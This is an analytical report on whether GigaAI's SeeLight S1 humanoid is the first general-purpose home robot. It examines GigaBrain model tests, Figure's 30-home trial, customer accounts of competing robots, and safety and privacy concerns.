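GigaAI's description makes most sense as a plan for a robot that ordinary families could buy in 2027 for about USD 15,000 and use for many chores. Nobody has fully done that yet, so an earlier companion robot such as Pepper would not disprove the claim that SeeLight S1 is the first.

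The S1's price alone wouldn't make it a first. The price would be a quarter lower than NEO's and about the same as Wakamaru's in 2005, without adjusting for inflation. Isaac 0, which does one chore, costs roughly half as much as the S1, and Futuring's F2 also has a lower starting price. GigaAI's figure may be a target for hardware cost rather than a retail price.

GigaAI was also not the first to plan for a mass market. It announced an order for 100 robots, while 1X had announced its price and taken 10,000 bookings by early November 2025. 1X intends to build robots for tens of thousands of homes.

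GigaAI could still be the first company to sell families a humanoid that does a good range of housework without a person's help. As of December 2026, no company seems to have done this. NEO's early buyers will need a remote operator for complex chores, X Square sends a cleaner with its robot, and Futuring's rental robot does only light tidying. GigaAI says the S1 works independently and has not announced anything like NEO's Expert Mode. To be first, the company would have to sell the robot and show that it can do its chores in homes where it hasn't trained.

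## Experiments on robots doing chores in unfamiliar homes

GigaAI doesn't seem to have published any test of the S1 in an unseen home. The Wuhan demonstration took place in an apartment where the robots had practised. Better evidence comes from GigaAI's research papers, which report tests of its software on other robots, and from two American companies that tried their robots in homes where the robots had not trained.

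### From an instruction to a movement

Zhu Zheng has described the S1's control system as a complete loop from perception to action, according to Stuff. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-0.7*, explain how such a loop works in the vision-language-action model that GigaAI released in August. The model has three parts, which are easiest to think of as a planner, a predictor and a controller. If someone asked a robot to heat some chicken wings, they would work roughly like this:

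1. The planner takes in the camera images and the request. It writes a short description of the scene and chooses the next subtask, such as opening the microwave door.
2. The predictor, which is a world model, generates a short video of how the scene should change during that subtask. The last frame, here an open door, becomes a target image. The predictor also estimates how much of the subtask the robot has completed.
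3. The controller combines the subtask, the target image, the latest camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs an "action chunk", which is a short run of movements.
4. The robot carries out the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the loop starts again. Once the door is open, the planner moves on to the next subtask.

The example in the paper is simpler. Given the instruction to hang an item on a hanger, the planner identifies hats and bags and selects picking up the red hat as the robot's first step.

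The controller produces its movements by a method called flow matching. During training, the software takes a recorded movement *a* and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

The mixture is pure noise when *τ* is 0 and the recorded movement when *τ* is 1. The network receives the mixture and the camera images and learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. A robot at work has no recorded movement, so the controller starts from noise and follows the predicted direction until it reaches a usable movement. In GigaAI's comparison of designs, the version it chose took 0.22 seconds to do this.

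The loop does not check results very strictly. The predictor's estimates respond to mistakes, in one example falling sharply when a box lid drops and rising again when the robot recovers it. In training, the controller uses these estimates to learn which movements went with progress. But when the robot is at work, the software just has the controller act as if progress were rising. It doesn't compare several possible movements and pick the best, so most of the correction depends on the controller responding well to the next set of images.

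Memory helps a robot finish a chore because a half-finished chore can look the same at two different stages. In one of GigaAI's tests, a robot that saw only the current image kept returning to the same position and repeating the same action. A version that also saw the preceding images got out of the cycle.

The predictor also helps. It raised the success rate of a pair of tabletop arms at gift wrapping from zero to 80 per cent, and that of GigaAI's Maker H01 robot at sorting cubes from 40 to 55 per cent. The arms already folded clothes successfully every time, but the predictor cut their average time from 107 to 75 seconds.

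This design supports Zhu's statement that the S1 doesn't follow a script. The same controller can fold a shirt or open a microwave, and it generates each movement afresh. But it can only generate movements related to those in its training data, so how general the robot is depends largely on that data.

### Training data from a world model

GigaAI also uses world models to make training data. *GigaWorld-0* (2025) calls this a "data engine". The world model takes a recording of a real interaction, such as a robot lifting a cup from a wooden table, and generates versions in which the table, the lighting or the room looks different but the interaction stays the same. The robot can therefore learn that the movement works in many settings without anyone filming it in each one.

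One GigaWorld-0 tool turns first-person videos of people into movements a robot could carry out. Ye and colleagues say that *GigaBrain-0* (2025) learned partly from generated data of these kinds, including videos that showed an action from a new viewpoint. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) added a world model's predictions to guide the controller.

GigaBrain-0.7 learned movements from about 37,000 hours of recordings. Real robots supplied 55 per cent, and people using handheld grippers supplied another 22 per cent. World models generated 11 per cent, and the rest came from first-person videos and conventional simulation. Generated video therefore supplemented the other data, although GigaAI's publicity features it prominently.

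GigaWorld-0 reports that generated data made robots more successful, including in situations they had not trained for. Such data probably helps most with variation in appearance. A world model can easily give a kitchen different tiles, but it has no direct measurement of how hard a particular fridge door is to pull. A November article in the People's Daily overseas edition similarly says that simulated data can teach many skills cheaply but is a poor substitute for real physical feedback, especially with soft objects and complicated contact, both of which laundry involves.

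Ye and colleagues tested which kinds of data help. They started with 3,000 hours of robot recordings and found that adding either handheld-gripper recordings or first-person videos improved the results, and adding both worked best. The experiment left out generated video, so it doesn't show how much the world model contributed.

### The S1 and the published models

The version of GigaBrain that the S1 runs isn't publicly known. Dou reported that GigaAI used its GigaWorld and GigaBrain models to launch the robot, but gave no version numbers. GigaBrain-0.7 came out about three months after the launch, so the robots in the June demonstration probably ran an earlier version. GigaAI may have updated them since.

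The S1 does not appear in the August paper, although the paper's author list includes Zhu Zheng, Ye Yun and the S1's project manager, Shang Dengke. The only robot named on the download page for the model, GigaAI's *GigaBrain 0.7 3.5B Base*, is the Maker H01.

The paper lists 16 types of robot in its training data, but not the S1. The H01 alone accounts for 44 per cent of the real-robot video frames. Yet two S1s had spent up to a month practising chores in Wuhan, which would normally produce recordings. GigaAI may have left these recordings out, or it may have counted them as H01 data because the robots share a design. The second explanation would fit the resemblance that Stuff noticed, though the list by itself is weak evidence of a shared design. Either way, tests on the H01 are the closest available substitute for published tests of the S1.

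### GigaAI's tests on real robots

Ye and colleagues tested GigaBrain-0.7 on the H01, which has a head, a waist and two arms, and on a pair of inexpensive tabletop arms from AgileX. They usually ran each task 10 to 20 times and counted a run as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. For the main test, engineers first trained every model further on recordings of the same robot doing the same task. The table shows the H01's results with GigaBrain-0.7, with an older GigaAI model, and with π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence.

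| Task on the Maker H01 | GigaBrain-0.7 | GigaBrain-0.1 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up and washing dishes | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Putting away household items | 92% | 79% | 92% |
| Preparing and heating food | 85% | 40% | 50% |
| Kneading play-dough | 79% | 42% | 50% |
| Arranging tableware | 76% | 46% | 51% |
| Sweeping up rice | 46% | 25% | 25% |
| Sorting cubes | 42% | 21% | 8% |
| Average | 74% | 43% | 45% |

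These are good results, and some of the tasks are close to what the S1 did in front of reporters, which makes it more believable that the demonstration fairly showed what the robot can do in a place it knows. Two other models, from the Chinese companies Galaxea and Xiaomi, averaged 8 and 33 per cent.

However, the numbers of trials are small. A robot that fails about one time in seven could still succeed in 20 trials out of 20. The paper's 75.6 per cent score for tableware cannot come from 20 or fewer all-or-nothing trials, so that task must have had more trials or been scored by individual pieces of tableware.

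GigaBrain-0.7 also had an advantage over π0.5 on the H01, because much of its general training came from that robot. Physical Intelligence released π0.5 seven months before GigaAI unveiled the H01. The extra training on each task would have made up only some of the difference. The gap was much smaller on the AgileX arms, where GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 85 per cent and π0.5 averaged 77 per cent.

A second test is more relevant to whether the word "general-purpose" is accurate. Ye and colleagues ran GigaBrain-0.7 after its general training, with no extra practice on the task. The H01 averaged a 58 per cent success rate on familiar tasks, which included tidying a couch and throwing away rubbish. Its average fell to 13 per cent when the tasks involved objects, layouts or instructions that weren't in the training data. The success rate of the AgileX arms fell from 63 to 27 per cent.

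The H01's three unfamiliar tasks were folding jumbled clothes, sorting items and heating something in a microwave. Its success rates were 30, 10 and 0 per cent, but the text version of the paper's chart doesn't clearly show which rate belongs to which task.

 Microwave heating therefore worked at most three times in ten.

This contrast suggests that the S1's practice in the Wuhan apartment made a large difference. The H01 succeeded at preparing and heating food 85 per cent of the time after training on that task. The two microwave tests weren't identical, so the exact gap means little, but Ye and colleagues describe generalising to new tasks and settings as an unsolved problem.

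The unfamiliar conditions were also easier than those in a stranger's home. In one example, the H01 correctly handled grapes, which were not in its training data, in a scene that was new to it. But the paper describes no tests in people's homes, where the furniture, objects and lighting would all be new at once.

GigaAI's partial answer to this is to let the robot practise. In a third set of tests, robots learned from their own successes and failures while a person stepped in to correct them at difficult moments. Average success on four tasks rose from 30 to 100 per cent. Ye Yun seemed to promise this direct kind of learning. However, the tasks were packing a gift box, threading cable ties and two assembly jobs, and the method needs a trained operator. To use it in a customer's home, GigaAI would have to send someone or take control remotely.

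### Physical Intelligence's kitchen and Figure's 30 homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes an early example of a robot doing chores in an unfamiliar home. The company argued that agility was no longer the biggest challenge in robotics, and that a robot cleaning homes would have to do even simple tasks correctly among unfamiliar objects and furniture. In its test, a robot cleaned a kitchen in a home absent from the training data, following broad instructions such as to close the cabinets, wipe up a spill and put the dishes in the sink.

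That was in April 2025, 13 months before the S1's launch. It was a research result, not a product, but it means GigaAI wasn't the first to take this kind of software into a real home. Later Physical Intelligence models added abilities that also appear in GigaBrain-0.7. Ye and colleagues describe one model that learned from practice and expert corrections, and another, π0.7, that used generated target images and a memory of recent views.

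Figure ran a much larger test in September 2026 with its two-legged Figure 03, which it had presented without opening consumer orders. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent its robots in without any new training. The robots ran a model called Helix 2.5.

The robots did three chores. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the rules for success were strict:

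- In the living room, the robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys.
- It had to fold the towels completely and place them in a basket.
- On the bed, it had to straighten the pillows and pull the covers flat over the upper part of the mattress.

A robot that put away all but one of the toys got no credit. A trial also counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. For each chore, Figure used the same software version in every home and checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the data for that chore.

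爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, in an evaluation it describes as blind. If the trials were independent, chance alone would move the result by about five percentage points either way. Trials in the same home aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The comparison model had the same design and the same training on the three chores, but it had not first learned from Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of people. It succeeded only 9 per cent of the time. Learning a chore in some homes was therefore far from enough to do it in others, and most of the other model's success came from its training on Index.

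Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that people in more than 100 countries had uploaded over 16 million videos through an app. 腾讯科技 reports that by September, Index was growing by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate it would gain about 50,000 hours a day, more than all the movement recordings used for GigaBrain-0.7. The two totals aren't equivalent, because an hour of human video is less directly useful to a robot than an hour of robot data. But if robots need broad experience to work in new homes, GigaAI still has to collect much more data.

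Figure's result is narrower than its publicity might suggest. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, points out that Figure made a separate controller for each of the three chores from one base model. The test shows that a robot can do familiar chores in new homes with new objects, but it doesn't show whether the robot could do a fourth chore on request.

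The setting was also easier than ordinary family life in some ways. Figure's staff chose the objects and arranged each scene, and the homes were rentals, so they probably had no children or pets. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that a person hands the robot the basket for the toys in one video. It also reports that tidying the room took about a minute and a half, while folding four towels took more than five minutes.

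Figure designed, ran and scored the test itself. It published about four hours of video, far more than GigaAI has shown of the S1. But 420 trials of a minute and a half each would last more than ten hours, so the video probably covers only some of them. Liu Shaoshan, the AIRS researcher, told the People's Daily overseas edition that the result was real progress but still needed independent verification and was clearly short of commercial reliability. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, also sees a substantial gap between these results and dependable housework.

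More data may close part of that gap. Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data and found that their errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily. Figure could forecast the largest model's error very accurately from those of the smaller models. But we can't calculate how many chores a robot will finish from its prediction error, so we can't use the trend to predict when 56 per cent might become 95.

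### Near-perfect scores in simulation

In June 2026, the Shenzhen robot maker Dobot (越疆) reported that a robot model averaged 99.25 per cent on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms. 陈紫嫣 (2026), in *越疆发布新款机器人，宣称人工智能已能“理解物理世界”*, presented this as the best result in the world and connected it to a new companion robot for the home.

A LIBERO score is little evidence of how well a robot will work in a new kitchen, because the test closely resembles the training. Models normally learn from demonstrations of the benchmark's tasks and then repeat those tasks in the same simulated scenes, with small changes in starting positions. A high score shows that the model has learned those tasks well. The simulated objects also have fixed, simplified physical properties, whereas a real kitchen might have a sticking drawer, a wet plate and a bin bag that changes shape when the robot grips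 it.

Results on another simulated benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, show how much the scenery can matter. Models learn 50 tasks in clean scenes, then attempt the same tasks in clean scenes and in scenes with random visual and environmental changes. Ye and colleagues report that π0.5's success rate was 71 per cent in the clean scenes and 46 per cent in the changed ones, while the rate for a model called X-VLA dropped from 68 to 21 per cent.

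GigaBrain-0.7 was an exception, scoring 67 per cent in the clean scenes and 68 per cent in the altered ones. This is some of the best evidence that GigaAI's training makes its robots less dependent on familiar surroundings. But the result doesn't fully carry over to real robots, since the same model scored only 13 per cent on the H01's unfamiliar tasks. The comparison is a little unfair to GigaAI because the model had practised the RoboTwin tasks and had no such practice on the H01. However, a household robot would often have to do tasks it hadn't practised.

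Scores also depend heavily on which benchmark a company chooses. On EBench, which includes moving around and longer tasks, GigaBrain-0.7 completed 33 per cent, more than the other publicly available models in the paper's comparison. Dobot's model scored three times as high on LIBERO, but the two tests measure different things, so the scores can't be compared directly.

### How small errors add up

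Robots fail at long chores more often than their success rate on single actions suggests. Heating food takes the S1 more than ten steps, according to Wu's report from the model apartment. If each of a chore's *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole chore succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

A robot that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time would complete a ten-step chore about 90 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step, it would complete the chore only about 60 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent a step, a robot that did seven such chores in a row, one for each of the S1's subtasks, would complete all of them only about 49 per cent of the time.

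Retrying changes this a great deal. If the robot has probability *d* of noticing a failed step and being able to try again, allowing one retry raises the step's chance of success from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*. The table applies this formula to a robot that succeeds at 95 per cent of its first attempts.

| First-attempt success per step | Retries | One ten-step chore | Seven chores in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
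| 99% | None | 90% | 49% |
| 95% | None | 60% | 3% |
| 95% | One, after half of all failures | 77% | 16% |
| 95% | One, after every failure | 98% | 84% |

A clumsy robot that always notices its mistakes would therefore finish more chores than a much steadier one that never notices them. Figure's robots showed some ability to recover from mistakes. 智东西 describes one that missed its grip on the last toy and tried again from another angle, and 腾讯科技 reports that robots stepped back, changed their stance or walked round to the other side of the bed. The 56 per cent success rate already includes the benefit of these recoveries.

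Retries help less than the table implies, for two reasons. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as dropping a glass or spilling milk on the carpet. A second attempt is also likely to fail for the same reason as the first if, for example, the robot can't see a transparent lid. Retrying can even make things worse when the software doesn't keep track of what the robot has just tried, as happened when GigaAI's robot kept repeating the same action.

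Failures also tend to cluster by home. A robot that can't work one family's microwave will fail at heating food there every day, while the family next door has no trouble. An average of 56 per cent could mean that most homes get a robot that works about half the time, or that some get a good robot and others a nearly useless one. A company planning to sell robots would need to know which is true.

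GigaAI's 85 per cent success rate for preparing and heating food is respectable for a research model. But a household robot that did seven chores a day at that rate would fail about seven times a week, and somebody would have to notice each failure and finish the job. At 56 per cent, it would fail about three times a day.

### What a test of the S1 would need

None of these results shows that the S1 is general-purpose. GigaAI's tests on the H01 come closest, but they suggest only that the robot can learn a fair range of chores if engineers train it on each one. The H01 averaged 13 per cent on unfamiliar tasks, a low score on the closest measure of general-purpose ability. Figure's test is better evidence that a robot's skill at chores can carry over to new homes, but it involved another company's robot, software and data.

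A convincing test of the S1 could borrow most of Figure's rules. An independent laboratory would choose perhaps 30 homes of different sizes, and GigaAI would collect no data in them beforehand. The robot could make its usual map of the rooms, since a customer's robot would do that too. The testers would keep the same software version throughout, score only complete chores, and count any human help, including from a remote operator, as a failure.

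The list of chores would have to go beyond Figure's. Some should come from the S1's seven subtasks, to test whether its existing skills work in unfamiliar homes. Others should be chores that GigaAI hadn't trained the robot to do and didn't know about until the day of the test.

To be 95 per cent confident that a robot succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time, testers would need to see 59 successes with no failures. GigaAI usually runs 10 to 20 trials, which is enough to compare two models but too few to establish that level of reliability. The testers should also record how long each chore took and whether the robot broke anything, because a failure that floods the kitchen is much more serious than one that leaves it as it was.

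Outsiders could already do some of this testing, because GigaAI has released the base version of GigaBrain-0.7 for anyone to download. A laboratory with a pair of AgileX arms could test the model in several real kitchens, although the results would apply only indirectly to the S1.

The planned family trial could test more directly how GigaAI's robots perform in unfamiliar homes. According to eWeek, GigaAI says the project is meant to find out whether its robots can handle the unpredictability of daily life, rather than staged demonstrations. The most useful figures would come from the first day in each home, before the robot had learned anything from operating there.

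## Reports from people who have used household robots

No known report quotes anyone who has lived with an S1, so first-hand accounts of household robots must come from other companies' customers. 房 and colleagues report that tests in the Optics Valley Residence began on 31 May 2026. The S1 was to move into residents' homes only later, so probably no resident lived with one during the first weeks of testing.

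Users of other robots can still describe what goes wrong in a home and how much help a robot needs there. X Square's cleaning robot is the closest comparison.

### Where the complaint about the four books came from

In their June article about the S1, Shen and Du repeated three complaints from people who had tried robot housekeeping. Tidying four books could take more than five minutes, folding one garment often took over ten, and the robot sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug. They credited "some media reports" and didn't name the robot.

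The complaint about the books almost certainly concerns X Square's robot. *China's X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen* (Hu, 2026) describes a visit that the news service Yicai booked and paid for, during which the robot took about six minutes to arrange four books neatly. Yicai published the article on 28 May, ten days before Shen and Du's, and it is unlikely that two separate tests both used exactly four books. Hu doesn't name the model, but AFP had seen a Quanta X1 Pro working for the same service a week earlier.

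The source of the other two complaints is unknown. AFP watched the Quanta X1 Pro spend several minutes folding a pair of trousers, but "several minutes" is less than ten, and AFP published its report four days after Shen and Du's. Neither Hu nor AFP mentions a mug. These two complaints may come from other X Square customers or from people who tried a different robot, but nothing connects any of the three complaints to the S1.

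### What X Square's customers saw

A human safety supervisor accompanied the robot on Yicai's visit. It worked only in open areas such as the living room and hallway, and it couldn't sweep, mop or reach into corners, tasks that make up much of ordinary cleaning. Hu writes that the robot seemed unsure what to do when something unexpected happened, and that a poor network connection could make its movements shaky.

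This was much less than X Square had led people to expect. In April its chief executive, Wang Qian, told Zhao that the robot should in theory manage any task within its physical reach when it entered homes in May, with remote staff as a backup. He hoped it would do most of the housework from its first day.

Tan Pei, the customer AFP met, was happier. She works in advertising and had booked the robot for her Beijing flat to "see what it could do", and she thought it folded a pair of trousers "quite well". AFP reports that the robot gripped the trousers, raised its upper body to pull the fabric taut, laid them flat and folded them in half. It chose its own jobs by looking around the room, because it couldn't yet take spoken orders. The S1 has an advantage here, since Wu could tell it what she wanted to eat.

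Lin Meiqiong, the 56-year-old cleaner who worked beside the robot, said it had "reduced the workload a bit". But an engineer also came to the flat, so the visit probably took more human labour than an ordinary clean.

Other accounts are less favourable and less direct. 金角财经's *149元请机器人上门保洁，自变量的野心藏不住了* (2026) reports that people who tried the service saw the robot pause for several minutes before a simple movement while tidying a desk, and that it failed to find the shoe cabinet. The article doesn't name these customers or say how many there were. It estimates that the robot could need half an hour for a job that takes a cleaner one minute. Even 梁, whose article is sympathetic to X Square, warns that the robot might put slippers in the kitchen or stop halfway through wiping a table.

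When 温 asked about customers' complaints that the robot was slow and noisy, X Square's head of algorithms, Gan Ruyi, agreed that the technology had room to improve. He added that real users don't live according to a script.

The robot spent six minutes on four books, or about 90 seconds on each. At that speed, it could handle 120 objects in a three-hour visit if it never got stuck. Figure's robot was much faster in September, when it tidied a room in about a minute and a half, or roughly six seconds per toy, but dropping toys into a basket takes less precision than lining up books.

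Slowness matters less if owners can do something else while the robot works, but noise makes that harder, especially in a small flat or when a child is asleep. The S1 may be quieter than other robots. Wu described it as almost silent, though she was in a 150-square-metre apartment.

The customers were also unusual. The supervisor told Hu that most of them were interested in robots, including content creators who wanted to film one and parents who wanted their children to see one working. They may enjoy watching a robot struggle with a book, but someone who only wanted a clean flat might have been much more critical.

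The number of customers is unclear. The supervisor said the service had received more than 400 orders by late May, but AFP reported two weeks later that about 200 households had booked. Some households may have booked more than once, or AFP may have used an older figure. Either way, most public information about these visits comes from a few of them.

A few visits show that the robot can fold trousers in a stranger's home and that it can get stuck on a simple job, but not how often it does either. Everyone in these accounts had the robot for an afternoon at most, so they can't tell us what it's like to live with. Futuring's renters keep their robots for a month and would know more, but 胡 quotes only the company's co-founder on how households use them.

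### Testing NEO with an operator in a headset

Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal did the best-known press test of 1X's NEO. Citing her coverage, Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that NEO still needed a person's help to learn jobs such as loading a dishwasher, fetching water from the fridge and cleaning a kitchen counter. The helpers controlled it through Quest 3 headsets.

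Reviewers disagreed about whether this was an acceptable way to launch a product. Touretzky praised Stern's video for explaining the technology's limits and the ethical issues, and agreed with the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee's criticism of 1X's "fake it 'til you make it" strategy. 1X can reply that it tells customers about the operators. The disagreement is about whether a company should advertise abilities it expects its robot to learn after people have bought it.

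In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) was impressed by what NEO could do under remote control but saw a "major gap" between that and the autonomy 1X had promised for 2026. He wrote that he had never seen a humanoid do a household chore from start to finish. For laundry, that would mean emptying the pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting everything away.

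The S1's press demonstration covered only the end of that list. GigaAI's video covers more of it, but none of the reports mentions pockets or stains, so an owner would still have to sort the laundry and check trouser pockets for tissues.

A remotely operated robot still shows what its body can do. Tau Robotics, a Californian start-up with fewer than ten staff, began advertising a humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco in the summer of 2026. In one of its videos, a robot picks up some litter while mopping and puts it in the bin. In another, it washes and dries its hands. 量子位's *“天线宝宝”机器人上门做保洁，200元/小时，纯·人工·智能* (2026) reports that people controlled the robot throughout. It also reports that the videos run at normal speed, while most videos of home robots run at twice the real speed or more.

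If a person can make such a robot clean at a reasonable pace, its motors and hands are not the main reason it does housework slowly. X Square's hardware is different, so the comparison is rough, but the long pauses its customers describe also suggest a software problem. Hands still matter for harder jobs. Christoforos Mavrogiannis, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told AFP that companies had not yet built robot hands as dexterous as a person's.

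There will be no reports from NEO owners until 1X delivers some of the robots. The first owners will be able to check things that press tests couldn't, such as whether the robot needs less help after a month. They will also find out how much housework it can do on one battery charge, which depends partly on how fast it moves. Merritt says a charge lasts four hours.

### What exhibitors admitted in Shanghai

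Staff from Fourier and Spirit AI told 胡 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that their robots' housework was only a demonstration. Neither company had plans at the time to enter homes. Visitors who had only seen the stands could easily have thought otherwise, since Fourier called its exhibit a day in the life of a robot butler.

胡 noticed that some of the robots moved slowly and didn't respond promptly to spoken instructions in the noisy hall. A family kitchen is quieter than a trade fair, but it may have a television, an extractor fan and several people talking. The Wuzhen exhibition in November had similar problems. The robot dog there couldn't demonstrate finding lost objects, and the People's Daily overseas edition reported that another robot stopped responding properly during an interaction.

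Fourier's chief executive, Gu Jie, was also cautious, like the staff on its stand. He told a forum in September that nobody could say whether robots would take three years or five to enter homes. He expected controlled business settings to remain the main market for the next three to five years, 李 reported. These statements deserve some weight because they go against Fourier's interest in making its robots sound advanced. But they also suit a company that sells to businesses, and Fourier's plans don't show what another company's robot can do.

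Futuring's Louis Shen, who sells to households, told 胡 that his team spent a long time experimenting before its robots could enter even some homes. Early training covered only some of the situations the robots met there, and keeping them stable was another major difficulty. These problems are useful evidence about the S1's prospects because Futuring's robot attempts much less housework than GigaAI's video shows.

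### Safety around children and pets

Sun Tao, a professor at Tianjin University, told 房 and colleagues that a robot weighing 40 to 45 kilograms could injure people by falling over, however good its software was. He also said that most humanoids drive their arms rigidly to a set position, so if the cameras' distance estimate is off by a centimetre or so, the arm can hit something with a force equal to the weight of tens of kilograms.

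In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, alleged that a malfunctioning Figure 02 had cut a gash a quarter of an inch deep in a steel refrigerator door during an internal test. This is one side's account in a legal dispute, and Figure has since introduced a newer robot. But the company supervises its tests, and a similar malfunction at home could injure a child standing nearby.

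The S1 stops on contact, which should make a collision less serious but can't prevent one. Stopping also helps little if the robot is carrying hot soup, which will keep moving when the arm stops. A better system would slow down before it touched anyone. Chen Yihao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, is developing one that combines a pressure-sensitive skin with ultrasonic sensors like those in a car's parking system. He told 房 and colleagues that a large robot following a planned path can't detect a child or pet that approaches from behind.

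For now, companies rely heavily on people. Yang Jianfei of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told AFP that robots in homes still need a human nearby who can activate an emergency stop. *给“机器人进家”多点耐心* (2026), a commentary in the People's Daily overseas edition, also calls on companies to keep a one-touch shutdown and a way for people to take control. These precautions are sensible, but a shutdown button protects only those who can reach it and know when to press it, which excludes toddlers and older people who have fallen.

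There have been too few visits to show that the robots are safe. If X Square completed 400 visits without injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as one injury in about 134 visits, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a robot that made one visit a day would injure someone two or three times a year. The real rate may be far lower, but a staff member was usually there to step in, so even a perfect record wouldn't show that a robot is safe on its own.

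Yang also said that the industry has no recognised safety standards, though ISO 13482 has set safety requirements for personal care robots since 2014, including mobile robots that fetch and carry things for people. But the standard predates vision-language-action models by years, and a robot that generates each movement afresh is harder to test than one with a fixed set of movements. Yang probably meant that companies haven't agreed on how to test such robots. Reports on the S1 don't mention certification under any standard.

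Families would also need to know who is responsible when something goes wrong. The commentary's examples are a robot that doesn't raise the alarm when an elderly person falls, and one that misjudges a situation and delays help. These questions would arise quickly in GigaAI's planned family trial, for which a couple aged 75 had applied. The commentary suggests rental insurance as one way to reduce the cost of experiments. Insurance could pay for damage such as a scratched floor, but families would still have to decide whether to leave the robot alone with a grandparent.

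Hardly anyone outside the companies has described what happens when a household robot breaks. On X Square's visits, an engineer or supervisor could deal with a fault immediately and take the robot away afterwards. An owner would have to wait for a technician, perhaps with a heavy machine blocking the hallway. The technician would have to check that the arms still stopped properly, because a badly calibrated sensor could make a robot dangerous even if it seemed to work.

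### Cameras and remote help

Household robots need cameras, so people who live with one must accept a moving camera in rooms where they dress, argue and take medicine. Valeria Alessandra Macalupu Chira of Queensland University of Technology told AFP that people don't know where the data goes or who looks at it.

X Square says it has dealt with much of this. According to Gan, the robot masks all the data on-device to protect privacy, and 梁 reports that the company doesn't share the data with third parties. Masking can hide a face or a document, but the robot still needs to see the room, so the images could still reveal how a family lives.

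If a weak network connection makes the robot's arms shake, as Hu said, then a computer or person outside the home probably helps control them. This is compatible with Gan's statement, because the robot could mask the images before sending them. But customers' privacy would then depend on the masking, and nobody independent seems to have tested how well it works.

Chen Yingying, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, would prefer robots to understand and decide everything offline, so that data never leaves the home. Some exhibitors in Shanghai told Hu that they already store a home's layout and the users' habits on the robot. Tian Hua, the chief executive of Swancor, said his company asks for users' consent before switching a robot's camera on or off.

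A robot that processes images locally and sends none out of the home can't get help from a remote operator when it is stuck. Until the software improves, customers will have to choose between a more private robot and one that finishes more of its work. GigaAI hasn't said which kind the S1 is.

### Learning in customers' homes

Li Yonglu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University sees these difficulties as an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. He argues that robots struggle with judgment, understanding and reasoning as well as movement, according to Shen and Du, who took his comments from the Chinese magazine Vista. The hesitation Hu saw fits this view, since the robot could pick up a book but could not adapt when circumstances changed. Li adds that clumsy robots have made people reconsider the value of domestic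 labour.

Liu Shaoshan, the researcher at AIRS in Shenzhen, divides the remaining work into intelligence, safety and reliability, cost, and social trust. On social trust, he told the People's Daily overseas edition that people must decide which tasks are suitable to hand over to a robot, as well as which ones it can do. He wants robots to help human carers look after children and old people without replacing the emotional ties between people. By his standards, a robot that passed every test of folding and fetching could still be unready for some of the families who applied to GigaAI's trial.

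Companies reply that waiting won't solve the problem, because robots can get the experience they need only in real homes. Ant Group's Zhu Xing argued at the September forum that robots should leave the laboratory and start work even while their abilities are in their "childhood", or their learning will be incomplete. Xu Huazhe, a Tsinghua professor who founded a robotics company, told 房 and colleagues that homes are messy and varied enough to teach a robot how complicated the world is, which repetitive factory data can't do. Mavrogiannis, an academic expert quoted by AFP, also thinks that putting a robot out in the world is more informative than keeping it in a laboratory.

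They are probably right that robots need data from homes, but a robot may not have to collect it. Chen Yihao's team records people doing housework while wearing light sensors that capture movement and touch. He expects to gather 600,000 hours of data this year, and says collecting enough with real robots at the traditional speed could take more than a century. Families could take part without having a 40-kilogram robot at home.

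Wearable sensors can't record a robot's own mistakes, though, and Gan considers these especially valuable. He doesn't believe that more data will automatically produce a breakthrough, and he thinks the data must also include failures and surprises from real interactions. That is the strongest reason to send an unfinished robot into a home, but it is also a reason for families to be careful, since the robot will make its most useful mistakes around their belongings.

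Companies could limit the damage by starting with easy jobs. The People's Daily commentary recommends fetching things, giving reminders, sweeping and keeping people company, and asks companies to publish what their robots can't do instead of promoting them as all-round butlers. To follow this advice, GigaAI would give trial families the list of seven subtasks before showing them the video of the robot cooking breakfast. The commentary also asks the public not to dismiss humanoids over a few videos of failures.
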